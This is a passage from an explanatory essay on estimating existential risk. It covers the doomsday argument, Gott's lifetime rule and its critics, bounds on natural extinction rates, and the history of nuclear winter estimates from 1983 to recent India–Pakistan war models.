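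Published figures for the rank range from about 50 to 100 billion, but the exact rank makes no difference here as long as it is below 200 billion. The prior and the choice of totals make a large difference. With a prior of 0.1 percent, the answer is 9 percent. If the prior stays at 5 percent but the larger total is 2 trillion, the answer is 34 percent. The argument therefore can't produce a probability of extinction by itself, because it only multiplies a person's existing odds by the ratio between the totals.

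*Apocalypse Now?* (2016), a defense of the argument, combines a birth rank of 100 billion with a model of future birth rates. The resulting forecast for this century is an extinction risk of about 0.2 percent a year, or about 18 percent over a hundred years. Varying the birth rank by a factor of three in either direction barely changes the forecast.

### An assumption that cancels the result

Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were drawn at random from some population of observers. This takes for granted that you would have been one of them. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for a larger population, since more people means more chances for one of them to be you.

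In the example, a future with 20 trillion people offers 100 times as many chances to exist as one with 200 billion. Before you consider your rank, the self-indication assumption therefore lowers the odds of the smaller total from 5:95 to 5:9,500. Learning your rank then multiplies those odds by 100, which restores them to 5:95. The two effects cancel exactly, whatever the totals.

| Way of reasoning | Probability of the smaller total |
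|---|---|
| Before considering your existence or your rank | 5% |
| Self-sampling alone, after learning your rank | 84% |
| With self-indication, before learning your rank | 0.05% |
| With self-indication, after learning your rank | 5% |

Bostrom's best-known objection to the self-indication assumption is a story about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two equally well-supported theories of the universe, and are about to run an experiment to decide between them. One theory implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells the physicists not to bother, because our existence already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times as likely, but few people would cancel the experiment for that reason.

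That is a good reason to distrust self-indication as a general rule, but self-sampling also has an odd consequence. In the example, a person's estimate rises from 5 to 84 percent even though they have learned nothing about any weapon, disease or asteroid.

In 2006, the statistician Radford Neal proposed instead that people reason from everything they know, including all their memories, and treat the evidence as the fact that somebody with exactly those memories exists. A person with your memories and birth rank can exist only if the total number of people ever born is at least as large as that rank. Knowing your rank therefore rules out smaller totals but does not change the relative odds of the remaining ones, so the answer in the example stays at 5 percent.

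Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, credit Neal's paper with inspiring their own but reject this conclusion. They imagine Alice, who has spent her whole life in a jail cell. Using Neal's method with a very open-minded prior, she could infer from her own existence, with 99.9 percent confidence, that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. They think nobody should be able to learn that much about the galaxy from a cell. They therefore add a second piece of evidence, that Alice is the one observer, out of all those who exist, whose memories she has to reason from. This removes the inference about life on other planets but brings back the preference for smaller human populations, with a strength proportional to one over the total.

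Neal had objected to that preference because it implies that the last person alive after a disaster, whose rank is 1 counting backwards from the end, should conclude that few people ever lived. Brewer and colleagues accept the inference but argue that the survivor would know far more about past populations than we know about future ones, so the inference would have little effect. They call the preference for smaller totals mild, but in the example it multiplies the odds by 100. That would raise a well-supported prior of 1 in 10,000 to only about 1 percent. Most people's priors about the human future are little more than guesses, which are much easier to overturn.

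In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) doubts that there is always a correct rule. Suppose a man learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him. He may know every physical fact about both men without knowing which one he is. Adlam argues that he isn't rationally required to put the chance that he is the duplicate at 50 percent, because no physical process assigned him to one body instead of the other. Human beings are not exact duplicates, so the argument doesn't transfer directly to birth ranks, but it exposes a weakness in the comparison with the urn, where someone really draws the ball. Brewer and colleagues see no need for a literal draw. A game-show contestant can reasonably give each of three closed doors a one-third chance of hiding the prize without believing that anyone placed it at random.

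### Which humans count?

Even people who accept self-sampling have to choose a reference class, the population from which they count themselves as a random draw. It might be *Homo sapiens*, every species in the genus *Homo*, or all intelligent beings descended from us, including machines. Critics object that the choice is arbitrary and that it changes the forecast.

Leslie replied in his 1996 book *The End of the World* that people may choose the reference class more or less as they like, depending on whose future they want to know about. Brewer and colleagues develop a similar answer mathematically. One person can run the calculation for *Homo sapiens* and for the whole genus, and get compatible answers about two different groups. A broader class gives a person a higher rank, and so a more optimistic forecast for that class.

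This reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but it makes the result less alarming. If our descendants gradually became a different species, or handed over to machines that carried on what we value, human births would end without an existential catastrophe. An 84 percent chance that fewer than 200 billion *Homo sapiens* will ever live is therefore not the same as an 84 percent existential risk.

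Bostrom went further in his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*. He found no compelling reason to put people from very different periods into the same reference class, and someone who leaves future people out of the class learns nothing from the argument about how many there will be. He therefore considered the argument inconclusive. Brewer and colleagues disagree because they think the class must be at least as large as the group in question. For example, someone who wants to know what share of the British are Welsh can't reason from a class that contains only the Welsh.

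Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, uses a broad reference class to argue against technological optimism. If a new discovery will give humanity a billion more years, he asks, why are you not already a product of that discovery, such as an intelligent machine? By the same reasoning, he gives us about a one-in-a-billion chance of colonizing the galaxy and multiplying our numbers a billionfold, since we would then be among the first billionth of all humans. This would also explain why we see no alien civilizations, but unlike the Great Filter, the explanation doesn't involve anything that would stop us from spreading.

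### Gott's rule

Gott thought of his rule in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He had no reason to think he had come at a special moment in its history, so he gave himself a 50 percent chance of being in the middle half of the Wall's life. At the start of that half, one quarter of the Wall's life is over and three quarters remain, so its future is three times as long as its past. At the end of that half, its future is a third as long. Gott told a friend that the Wall had a 50 percent chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

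For publication he switched to the 95 percent standard scientists generally use. The middle 95 percent of a lifetime leaves out 2.5 percent, or one fortieth, at each end. When one fortieth of the lifetime is over, the future is 39 times as long as the past, and when 39 fortieths are over, it is 1/39 as long. So if a thing has lasted t years, there is a 95 percent chance that it will last between t/39 and 39t more years. More generally, the chance that it will last at least another Y × t years is 1 / (1 + Y), so it has a 50 percent chance of reaching twice its present age.

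*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so the rule gives us between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Gott's *Nature* paper, *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), states this as a total lifespan of 0.2 to 8 million years. He calls the underlying idea the Copernican principle because Copernicus showed that the Earth is not at the center of the universe. He also notes that the range is similar to the lifespans of other species. *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years, and the average mammal species lasts about 2 million.

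Even if we assume that we are not special, we still have to choose what we are a random sample of, and the estimate depends on that choice. Gott's interval treats the present as a random moment in human history, which implies about a 1 in 200,000 chance that we will go extinct in the next year. *Apocalypse Now?* treats a living person as a random human, and its figure of 0.2 percent a year is 400 times as high. There were few people for much of human history, so a random person is more likely than a random moment to come from a crowded period.

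### 44 shows and 313 leaders

On the day his *Nature* paper appeared, 27 May 1993, Gott looked up the 44 plays and musicals then open on and off Broadway. He telephoned each theater to ask how long its show had been running. Gott reports that 40 had closed by 2007, all within the limits his rule had set. *Marisol*, which had run for 7 days, lasted another 10, and *Cats*, which had run for 3,885 days, lasted another 2,663. The other four had already outlived their lower limits.

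A larger test covered the 313 heads of state and government in office on that same day. The rule was right about 295 and wrong about 17, with one case undecided, a success rate of 94.55 percent among decided cases. Three mathematicians at the University of Southampton also tested the rule, predicting that Britain's Conservatives, who had been in power for 14 years, would stay between 4.3 more months and 546 more years. The party lost office 3.6 years later.

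These intervals are extremely wide, with the upper limit always 1,521 (39 × 39) times the lower one. Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, gives the example of the journal *Nature* in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). *Nature* was 123 years old in 1993, and the rule gave it between 3.15 and 4,800 more years. Caves thought that anybody could have given so wide a range and been just as successful.

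Gott's forecast for President Bill Clinton, who had been in office for 127 days, shows how much ordinary knowledge can add.

| Method | Lower limit for days left in office | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule | 3 | 4,953 |
| Terms of earlier presidents | 72 | 4,295 |
| Constitutional limits and records of earlier presidents | 226 | 2,796 |

Clinton left office after 2,795 days, so all three intervals were correct. Gott accepts that the narrower intervals are better and compares his own to a less precise telescope. He recommends the rule for cases such as intelligent species, for which nobody has records of past lifespans.

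An interval can also contain the outcome even when the probabilities behind it are poor. In 1996 the science writer James Glanz asked Gott when the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, would win again. Gott was 95 percent sure that their next win would come after the next two years but before the year 5077, as Glanz (2000) recounts in *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*. The team won in 2005, and Gott counted this as a success. But Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, calculates that Gott's rule gave only a 10 percent chance of a win by then. Assuming that every major-league team was equally likely to win each year would have given 26 percent.

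Caves also considered the Chicago Cubs, who in 2008 had not won the World Series for 99 years. Gott's rule gave them a 50 percent chance of going another 99 years without a title, compared with 3.5 percent if every team had an equal chance each year. The Cubs won the World Series in 2016.

### Why a good record says little about a single case

Caves accepts that the rule works on a large collection of shows or leaders, but he argues that this success was guaranteed and doesn't support a forecast for a single thing whose age we know.

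If shows open at a steady rate, then of all the shows open on an ordinary day, whatever their ages, about half will be in the first half of their runs, and about 95 percent will be in the middle 95 percent of their runs. This doesn't depend on anything specific to theater, including whether shows typically last a week or a decade. It follows from choosing the day without regard to when the shows opened or closed.

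Then suppose you learn that one of the shows has been running for ten years. The useful comparison is now with other shows that reached ten years, and how many of those reached twenty depends on how long shows last. The show's age rules out total runs shorter than ten years but gives no further information about the longer ones, so their relative probabilities should stay as they were in your prior.

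Caves illustrates this with a timer set to run for exactly 30 minutes. If you find it running and can't see the dial, you can reasonably treat every split between elapsed and remaining time as equally likely, as Gott's rule requires. If the dial shows that 20 minutes have passed, the rule gives a two-thirds chance that at least 10 minutes remain, but you know that exactly 10 minutes remain. The rule also gives a woman of 50 an even chance of living to 100 and a one-in-three chance of living to 150.

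Gott calculates that his rule should be right for 96 percent of the people alive in 1993, but less often for the very young and the very old. For someone aged 95, the rule gives a lower limit of 2.4 more years of life, and roughly half of people that age die sooner. A method can therefore be right 96 percent of the time overall but about half the time for a person whose age we know.

Gott also defended his rule with a Bayesian calculation. He started with a vague prior for the total lifetime T, proportional to 1/T. If something lasts T years and we observe it at a random moment in that time, the chance of finding it at any particular age is also proportional to 1/T. Multiplying the two gives an updated distribution proportional to 1/T², from which his rule follows.

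According to Caves, this leaves out a step. A visitor who arrives at a random time is more likely to find a long-lived thing than a short-lived one, in proportion to its lifetime T. That factor cancels the second 1/T, just as the self-indication assumption cancels the effect of a birth rank. The visitor is left with the original prior, with the lifetimes already exceeded ruled out. Gott's rule is then right only if the original prior was proportional to 1/T². Such a prior suits something whose duration has no identifiable time scale, which a typical lifespan, a contract or a term of office would provide.

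Gott replies that the factor of T doesn't apply to humanity in the same way. Any opinion we form about our own prospects comes from looking at the one intelligent species we know, so it already reflects the fact that a species we can observe is likely to be long-lived. If we have no worthwhile opinion, he says, the vague prior is the best we can do. Caves agrees that Gott's rule is the best bet when nobody can identify a time scale. They disagree about how much we know in humanity's case. Gott would use the rule because we have no records of other intelligent species. Caves thinks our survival probably depends on what we do now and in the future, which no universal rule can take into account.

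Brian Weatherson's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) uses two plays to show that it is hard to assume complete ignorance consistently. Suppose play A has run for 100 weeks and play B for 10, so the two have been running together for 10 weeks. Gott's rule gives a 50 percent chance that B will still be running in 10 weeks, and a 50 percent chance that both will. Together, these figures imply that if B is still running then, A is certain to be. Readers replied that the rule should not apply to the combination, because we know how it came about. Weatherson answered that we know something similar about nearly everything, which would leave the rule with almost no uses.

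### Six old dogs

In 1999 Caves asked the members of his department about their dogs and had the details of 24 notarized. Six were more than ten years old. Gott's rule gave each of them an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog that it would not, at odds of two to one in Gott's favor. By his own rule, Gott could expect to win $3,000 from the six bets and had only an 11 percent chance of losing money.

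Gott turned the offer down. "I don't do bets," he told Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000). He also objected that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition, while his rule should work for a dog picked at random or, equivalently, for the whole group. He later calculated that his 95 percent intervals would be right for at least 22 of the 24 dogs. The only doubtful cases were two puppies, Brandy and Koko, which might live to more than 39 times their original age.

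All six of the old dogs had died by June 2008, before any could have doubled its age. Under Gott's rule, the chance that none would double its age was 1 in 64.

Gott was right that choosing the oldest dogs was not a fair test of how often the rule works across a group. But Caves selected the dogs only by age, which is the information the rule uses, and Gott has made many forecasts for individual things whose ages he knew, including humanity. A 12-year-old dog is unlikely to reach 24 because we know how long dogs live. We have no similar knowledge of intelligent species, so we can't judge whether one that is 200,000 years old is early or late in its lifespan, and the rule doesn't provide that information.

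### The same 200,000 years as a safety record

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the same number for a more cautious calculation in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They asked how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could have been, given that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk r is constant, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−r × t), so a high risk would make our survival extremely unlikely.

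| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 200,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 87,000 | About 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 870,000 | About 8 in 10 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. If the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* is a fair guide, the risk is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year.

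These estimates use survival as Caves recommends, to rule possibilities out. They put a ceiling on the risk and don't imply that humanity has to end within 7.8 million years or any other period. They can still be compared with Gott's lower limit, which gives a 2.5 percent chance of extinction in the next 5,100 years. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 would give 5.7 percent over that time, and 1 in 870,000, the ceiling from the longer record, would give 0.6 percent. Someone who accepts the longer record should therefore find Gott's rule too pessimistic about natural causes, although his forecast is meant to cover every cause.

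This calculation may be biased because only survivors can do it. If science takes a long time to develop, every species that examines its own past will find a long record of survival, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modeled this bias and found that it is usually small. When the ability to do science arises by chance, even if it is very unlikely in any given year, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two. In a very dangerous world, most species that developed science would have done so early, so they would look back on a short history. The bounds fail if science always takes a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years to develop. The researchers consider that implausible because chance plays some part in nearly all biological and cultural change.

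The calculation excludes dangers our ancestors didn't face, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. Nuclear weapons have existed for just 81 years, so the same method would only let us conclude that the yearly risk of extinction from them is probably below 2.8 percent.

### What someone making decisions could use

In 2006 human spaceflight was 45 years old, so Gott used his rule to give it an even chance of ending within another 45 years. He urged governments to establish a self-supporting colony on Mars within those 45 years, as insurance against a disaster on Earth. He estimated that a colony of eight people would need 501 tons of material on the Martian surface, and that a rocket NASA was then planning could deliver 1,808 tons in that time.

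Two inhabited planets would be safer than one whatever the chance of losing either, provided that the colony could survive alone, so the argument for insurance does not depend on the rule. The rule adds only a deadline, based on how long human spaceflight is likely to continue. But that depends on budgets, accidents and politics, and a planner could learn more by studying those.

The birth-rank argument is even harder to act on. It fails the factor test completely because it names no cause of extinction. It raises the odds of every early ending by the same rule, so it can't help a government choose between tracking asteroids and monitoring new diseases. It also has opposing effects on the stakes. In the example with 200 billion and 20 trillion people, the probability of an early end rises from 5 to 84 percent, but the expected total number of people falls from 19 trillion to 3.4 trillion.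 Anyone who cites the higher probability to show urgency should also use the lower expected total when describing the size of the future at stake.

The bound on natural extinction is more useful. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 amounts to about 1 in 870 per century. If a planner has good reason to think that nuclear war, engineered disease or AI poses a larger extinction risk than that, human-made dangers probably deserve more of the money than natural ones, depending on what it would cost to reduce each. The planner still needs another source for the estimate of the human-made danger.

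## How have the 1983 nuclear winter estimates held up, and what did they change?

Before 1983, estimates of the effects of a nuclear war mostly counted deaths from blast, burns and radiation. They ranged from several hundred million to 1.1 billion deaths, which would be the worst disaster in history but would leave most of humanity alive. *Nuclear Winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983) argued that smoke could make the aftermath worse than the war. The five scientists, including Sagan, had worked on volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and dust storms on Mars, and adapted their volcano models to a nuclear war.

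The idea behind the 1983 estimates came from Paul Crutzen and John Birks, who in 1982 had estimated how much sunlight smoke would block if a war set fire to a million square kilometers of forest. They had not tried to calculate the effect on temperature.

### From warheads to smoke

The first half of the 1983 calculation is a product model. For each kind of land, Turco and colleagues multiplied four numbers:

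smoke = area burned × fuel burned per unit of area × share of the fuel that becomes fine smoke × share of the smoke that rain does not wash out at once

Their baseline war had 10,400 explosions with a total force of 5,000 megatons. (A megaton equals a million tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 0.012 megatons.) A fifth of that force fell on cities and industry, and the rest on military targets. *Nuclear winter*, a 1985 review by Levi and Rothman in *Physics Today*, lists the values used to estimate the smoke.

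| Factor | Forests | City centers | Rest of cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned, square kilometers | 500,000 | 12,000 | 228,000 |
| Fuel burned, kilograms per square meter | 5 | 100 | 15 |
| Share of fuel that becomes fine smoke | 3.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Share of smoke left after the first rain | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Smoke, million tons | 81 | 14 | 115 |

In the outer parts of cities, for example, 228,000 square kilometers with 15,000 tons of burning fuel per square kilometer gives 3.4 billion tons of fuel. If 4.5 percent of that becomes smoke and rain removes a quarter of the smoke, 115 million tons remain. The three columns add up to 210 million tons, and smoke from fires that smoldered for longer raised the total to about 225 million.

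Some of these values had better support than others. SCOPE's *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, an international scientific review, cites an estimate that some modern city centers hold nearly as much fuel as Hamburg did before its wartime firestorm (470 kilograms per square meter), and that larger areas hold 110. The 1983 figure of 100 for city centers was therefore reasonable. The forest figure was a rough guess, and a more detailed study later found that an attack of 4,100 megatons outside cities would burn at most 70,000 square kilometers of forest. Researchers had data on the share of fuel that becomes smoke only from laboratory fires and deliberate forest burns.

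### From smoke to cold

The effect of smoke depends heavily on its height. Rain clears smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but fine particles can stay for more than a year in the stratosphere, which begins roughly 13 kilometers up at northern middle latitudes. According to DeHaas, only 5 percent of the baseline smoke reached the stratosphere.

Turco and colleagues then assumed that the smoke spread evenly over the northern hemisphere at once. That puts about 0.8 grams of smoke above every square meter. Each gram absorbs as much sunlight as 2 square meters of perfectly black material, and multiplying the two numbers gives an optical depth of about 1.6. When the sun is overhead, the share of direct sunlight that gets through the smoke is e^−1.6, or 20 percent. When the sun is 60 degrees from overhead, its light crosses twice as much smoke, and the share falls to 4 percent.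 Scattering and dust reduce both shares further.

Smoke blocks sunlight but lets most of the ground's heat escape, so it works like a greenhouse in reverse. Levi and Rothman used a deliberately crude heat balance to show how much the smoke's height matters. Without smoke, the surface in their example is at 30 °C. Smoke below the greenhouse gases lowers it to 9 °C, and the same smoke above them lowers it to −39 °C.

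In the baseline case, land in the northern hemisphere cooled by up to about 35 °C. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) describes land temperatures of −20 °C about a month after the war and below-average temperatures for 300 days. The abstract of *Nuclear winter* gives a range of −15 to −25 °C for many wars of several thousand megatons. When the model included dust but no smoke, land cooled by at most 7 °C, though the cooling lasted a long time.

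In his *Foreign Affairs* article *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan noted for comparison that the 1815 eruption of Tambora cooled the world by about 1 °C and spoiled the following summer in Europe and America. He reported that a drop of 12 to 15 °C would end wheat and corn growing in the United States. A group of 40 biologists who assessed the results concluded that "the possibility of the extinction of *Homo sapiens* cannot be excluded".

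The researchers had tested part of their calculation against volcanic eruptions. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the newspaper magazine *Parade*, reported that their calculated cooling after major eruptions, generally a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements. This supported their method of calculating temperature from particles in the air, at least for thin veils of dust, but provided no evidence about how much smoke a burning city makes.

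### How 100 megatons came to look like 5,000

The most surprising result was that a much smaller war would cool the land about as sharply as the baseline. In this scenario, 1,000 warheads of 0.1 megatons each exploded over cities, with a combined 2 percent of the baseline's explosive force. Opponents of nuclear weapons often cited the result as proof that even a small war could bring on a nuclear winter.

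Levi and Rothman found that the result depended on changed assumptions. For this case alone, Turco and colleagues had doubled the fuel in city centers, doubled the share of each city that counts as center, and more than doubled the share of fuel that ends up as lasting smoke. Together, these changes raised the attack's estimated smoke nearly tenfold, from about 14 million tons to about 135 million, or 60 percent as much as in the baseline war.

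The difference matters because Sagan put the threshold for severe effects at about 100 million tons. The city attack is above that threshold with one set of guesses and far below it with the other. None of the three changes looks outrageous, but all three shift the result in the same direction. A reader who saw only the megatons and the temperatures would have thought the two cases differed only in the size of the war.

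The attack was also larger than it sounds. Sagan described it as burning the centers of 100 major cities. Levi and Rothman calculated that the burned area was roughly 24,000 square kilometers, equal to a tenth of the urban area of about 1,000 cities. For 100 cities to account for that much, each would need a densely built center more than twice the size of Paris proper.

### What a single column of air leaves out

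The 1983 climate model was one-dimensional. It tracked sunlight, heat and particles through a single vertical column of air that represented the whole hemisphere, above a planet with no oceans. Turco and colleagues estimated that oceans would reduce the cooling by about 30 percent in the middle of continents and 70 percent near coasts.

A single column also has no winds and no gaps in the smoke. Gaps matter for the same mathematical reason that an empty galaxy was more likely than the average suggested. If smoke with an optical depth of 1.6 covers the whole sky, 20 percent of the overhead sunlight gets through. If the same smoke covers half the sky at twice the thickness, about 52 percent gets through on average, nearly all of it in the clear half.

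Sagan told readers of *Foreign Affairs* about many of these limits. He wrote that the calculations "are not, and cannot be, assured prognostications", and that winds might reduce a drop of 40 °C to 30 °C. He also listed reasons why the cold might last longer than calculated. For example, rain might not clean the upper air, and warm smoky air above a cold surface would hardly mix. Sagan left both kinds of correction out of the policy discussion, explaining that omitting the 30 percent reduction gave "a small margin of safety". That is a defensible way to plan for a disaster, but it moves the estimate closer to a worst case.

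Levi and Rothman gave each factor a range. They treated every value within a range as equally likely and concluded that a war like the baseline could produce anywhere from 4 to 318 million tons of smoke. Multiplying the midpoints of their ranges gives about 90 million tons, less than half the 1983 figure. A National Academy of Sciences study had a central estimate of 180 million tons, with a range from 20 to 650 million. In one early three-dimensional simulation, a tenth of the baseline's city smoke cooled only a few places by a few degrees. Even without disputes about the climate model, uncertainty about the amount of smoke therefore allowed outcomes from almost no effect to a catastrophe.

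### Milder cold that lasts longer

Other groups soon replaced the single-column model with three-dimensional ones. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which helps design American nuclear weapons, simulated the release of 150 million tons of smoke from five locations in July. Land under the smoke cooled by as much as 30 to 35 °C, while large areas of the globe were hardly affected. After about a month the smoke had spread almost evenly.

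A different simulation showed that sunlight would heat the smoke and make it rise. Smoke that started 2 to 5 kilometers up reached 15 to 25 kilometers, above nearly all rain. After 20 days, ten times as much smoke remained as when it could not absorb sunlight. Turco and colleagues had not included this effect in 1983.

The best-known revision was *Nuclear Winter Reappraised*, a 1986 article by Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research. They reported that land at northern middle latitudes would cool by very roughly 10 to 15 °C in July, closer to a nuclear autumn than a nuclear winter. They thought the chance of the original apocalyptic outcome had become vanishingly small, but still expected enough damage to harvests to put people in countries far from the war at risk of starvation.

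Turco, Toon and colleagues wrote in their own 1990 review, *Climate and Smoke*, that changes to the many factors had largely offset one another, so the predicted effects had changed little. This was partly true, since oceans and winds made the cold milder while rising smoke made it last longer. But the models of the early 1990s predicted average land cooling of 10 to 20 °C, about half the 1983 figure or less, so the review's phrase "relatively minor" understates the change.

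### What the Kuwait fires tested

In early 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned on television in January that smoke from such fires might rise high enough to damage farming in South Asia. Once the wells were burning, meteorologists at Britain's Met Office ran a climate model and expected strong cooling near the fires but little effect outside the region.

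The Met Office was right. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke used aircraft to measure the smoke that spring and published their results in *Science* in 1992. The smoke absorbed about three quarters of the sunlight over parts of the Gulf, but they judged its global effect insignificant. The fires produced fewer particles than forecasters had expected, and the smoke was less black, stayed low and soon left the air. Sagan admitted the error in his 1995 book *The Demon-Haunted World*, writing that temperatures had fallen by 4 to 6 °C over the Gulf but little smoke had reached the stratosphere.

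This is the clearest prediction test that anyone in the nuclear winter debate has faced, and Sagan failed it. It shows that he was too ready to assume black smoke would lift itself. It is weaker evidence about burning cities. Hobbs and Radke estimated that the fires produced 3,400 tons of soot a day, or less than a million tons over nine months. The wells were also separate jets of flame scattered across a desert. In a firestorm, many fires merge over several square kilometers and draw in air from all sides, and the column of hot air can carry smoke much higher. Levi and Rothman cite an estimate that the plume over Hamburg reached 13 kilometers, though only about 5 percent of the fire-bomb raids of the Second World War caused firestorms.

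### India, Pakistan and the quarrel over fuel

Research nearly stopped in the 1990s. It resumed in 2007, when Toon, the climate scientist Alan Robock and others studied a war in which India and Pakistan exploded 100 bombs, each about the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima, over each other's cities. They assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometers, as the Hiroshima bomb did, and that the fires would put 5 million tons of soot into the upper atmosphere. In their climate model, the global average temperature fell by 1.25 °C for several years, and rain and snow decreased by 10 percent.

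These fires would cover 1,300 square kilometers, so each square kilometer would yield about 3,800 tons of soot, roughly seven times the 540 or so tons of smoke per square kilometer from cities in the 1983 baseline. The figure is higher because the researchers estimated fuel from population density, and South Asian cities are very crowded. Their result still depends on this higher yield.

Robock's group also simulated a war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tons of smoke. The globe cooled by 7 to 8 °C for years and was still 4 °C cooler after a decade. This average includes the oceans, so it can't be compared directly with the 35 °C cooling estimated in 1983, which applied to land on a planet without oceans. Levi and Rothman treated 3 °C of cooling on such a planet as roughly equal to 1 °C over a real hemisphere. The later result is therefore less mild than it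 looks, and the cold lasts much longer than in the 1983 estimate.

Two groups then disagreed about the same India–Pakistan war. Michael Mills and colleagues calculated in 2014 that the world would cool by 1.1 °C in the first year and 1.6 °C after five years. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the other main designer of American nuclear weapons, used the same war and climate model but also simulated the fires. In their simulations, much less smoke rose to great heights, and they wrote that "none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter effect".

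Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that the fire Reisner's group had simulated was not typical of a densely populated Indian or Pakistani city. With little fuel, fires stay separate and their smoke stays low, where rain removes it. A firestorm can form when there is plenty of fuel and the winds are light. Wagman and colleagues at Livermore simulated the whole sequence again in 2020. The simulated smoke rose higher than in earlier studies and affected the climate more than Reisner's group had found, but for less time than Mills's group had calculated.

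| Estimate | War or fire | Cooling | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turco and colleagues, 1983 | 5,000 megatons, 225 million tons of smoke | Up to 35 °C on northern land, with no oceans | Below normal after 300 days |
| Turco and colleagues, 1983 | 100 megatons on cities, about 135 million tons | About as sharp | Shorter, because there was no dust |
| Thompson and Schneider, 1986 | Large US–Soviet war in July | Very roughly 10 to 15 °C on northern land | Mostly weeks |
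| Models of the early 1990s | Large US–Soviet war | 10 to 20 °C on land | Oceans still cooler after 20 months |
| Kuwait, measured in 1991 | Less than 1 million tons of soot | 4 to 6 °C over the Gulf, insignificant globally | While the wells burned |
| Robock's group, 2007 | US–Russian war, 150 million tons | 7 to 8 °C globally | More than a decade |
| Robock's group, 2007 | India–Pakistan war, 5 million tons | 1.25 °C globally | Years |
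| Mills and colleagues, 2014 | India–Pakistan war | 1.1 °C globally, later 1.6 °C | Coldest after five years |
| Reisner and colleagues, 2018 | India–Pakistan war | Small | First few years |
| Wagman and colleagues, 2020 | India–Pakistan war | More than Reisner's group found | Shorter than Mills's group found |

Researchers in this dispute agree that several million tons of soot in the stratosphere would cool the world, but they disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would put there. That was also the weakest part of the 1983 calculation.

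Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, described newer simulations by Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal and colleagues. They found strong surface cooling for several years. They also found that a fairly small war between India and Pakistan would damage the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia.

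In 2021 Congress asked for an independent assessment. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviewed the evidence but ran no models of its own. It proposed four wars for others to study, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and noted that many earlier studies had assumed far larger exchanges than today's stockpiles allow. It found climate simulations relatively robust but said much less is known about fires and their smoke. It concluded that nobody can calculate the precise consequences of any given war, because uncertainty accumulates at every step. Its main recommendation was that different groups run their models on the same cases, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

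A United Nations scientific panel is due to report in 2027. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), this will be the first UN study of the subject since 1988, and China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for it. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) confirmed in November that the panel was working.

### A threshold for the world's arsenals

Sagan based a policy proposal on the 1983 results before *Science* had published them. He argued that a nuclear winter would become possible at between 500 and 2,000 warheads, and that governments should reduce the world's arsenals below that level. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000 strategic warheads between them, so this meant a cut of more than 90 percent. He estimated that the United States had passed the threshold around 1953 and the Soviet Union around 1966.

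The argument for limiting arsenals didn't depend on an estimate of the probability of war. Below the threshold, no accident, miscalculation or mad leader could cause the climatic catastrophe, because there would be too few weapons to cause it. Sagan added future generations to the stakes, but the case for a limit holds without them.

He also used the threshold to argue against plans for a surprise attack. Destroying the other side's missiles, bombers and command posts would take 2,200 to 4,500 warheads. Such an attack would probably set off a nuclear winter and ruin the attacker, even if the victim never fired back.

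Sagan called the threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads very rough. It assumed warheads like those of 1983, fires in or near cities, and explosions close together in time. It also depended on the 100-megaton case. If 1,000 warheads over cities make 135 million tons of smoke, about 740 are enough to make 100 million tons. With the baseline's values for fuel and smoke, the same calculation gives about 7,000 warheads. A government that treated the threshold as a physical limit would have been relying on a choice of inputs.

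Later results also cast doubt on the idea of a threshold. Sagan expected only minor effects below it and rapidly worsening effects above it. In the 2007 simulations, 5 million tons of soot cooled the globe by 1.25 °C, and thirty times as much soot produced only about six times as much cooling. The first few million tons to reach the stratosphere do the most damage per ton, because later smoke shades ground that is already dark. A world with a few hundred warheads would be much safer than the world of 1983, but any number above zero may still be unsafe for the climate.

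Sagan foresaw that governments might draw other lessons. A country might move its missiles into cities and forests so that any attack on them would endanger the attacker too. A small nuclear power might build up its arsenal to the threshold for nuclear winter to be taken seriously. Armed forces might also want small, accurate warheads that explode underground and start few fires, and Sagan feared such warheads would make a first strike more tempting.

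### What governments did with the result

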